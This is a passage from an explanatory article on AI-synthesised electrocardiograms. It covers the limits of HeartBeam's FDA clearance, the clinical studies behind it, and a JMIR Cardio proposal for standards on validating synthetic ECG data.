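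Atrial flutter, in which the atria beat very fast but regularly, is another example. HeartBeam listed it as an intended use when it submitted the software, but it is not among the cleared uses. The FDA's summary gives no reason. One possible reason is that doctors recognise flutter partly by the shape of small waves between heartbeats.

The evidence consists of two clinical studies, described in the FDA summary that Innolitics' *HeartBeam AIMIGo with 12-L ECG Synthesis Software System* reproduces. The main study compared synthesised and standard ECGs for reading rhythms in 127 patients with a median age of 69. The other tested whether the result stayed stable when 45 patients held the device in slightly different positions. Both studies met all their goals, but the summary gives no numerical definitions of the goals and no accuracy figures. HeartBeam had earlier reported enrolling 198 patients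 at five sites, and the summary doesn't explain why the main study includes 127.

According to the FDA's summary, nobody has studied the synthesised ECG for anything beyond the listed rhythms, so the exclusions do not prove that the method fails on heart attacks. Some of the limits may also come from the recorder. An earlier clearance of the same device without the synthesis software, summarised by Innolitics, already ruled out using it to judge the T wave or other wave shapes.

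The FDA accepts AI for detecting heart attacks when a company seeks authorisation for that use. In September, Powerful Medical (2026) announced the authorisation of its Queen of Hearts program, which analyses ECGs for acute heart attacks that need urgent review by a cardiologist. Authorisation of a program that reads ECGs doesn't extend to reading ECGs generated by another program, because errors in the generated waves could change the result.

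### Proposals for invented recordings

The rules for synthetic patients are much less developed. Baschet and colleagues found no harmonised criteria for accepting such data as evidence about medical products. The European Medicines Agency's 2024 paper on AI mentions synthetic data but doesn't define when it is acceptable as evidence on its own. Baschet and colleagues add that the FDA's developing guidance on AI devices doesn't treat synthetic patients as a separate kind of evidence. For now, anyone who draws a conclusion from synthetic data has to confirm it on real data.

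Their viewpoint, published in *JMIR Cardio* in July 2026, proposes four actions:

1. Every study should include the three tests mentioned earlier, of fidelity, usefulness and privacy. Fidelity includes the shape of the QRS complex and the variation between heartbeats, and the test of usefulness is to train on synthetic data and test on real data. For privacy, the team should try to work out whose records were in the training set and to reconstruct sensitive details about them.
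2. Studies should report results separately for relevant demographic groups.
3. Each dataset should come with a statement of the purpose for which its makers validated it.
4. Cardiology societies and regulators should agree on minimum standards, beginning with low-risk uses such as the early training of models.

The statement of purpose is the most useful of these for generated signals in general, and HeartBeam's clearance shows how specific it can be. Reporting by group should also cover diagnoses, because Guan and colleagues' results for atrial fibrillation and heart attacks differ far more than their average suggests. The proposals set no numerical limits. They also don't require fidelity tests in millivolts, so a team that normalised the signals first could miss errors in their size.
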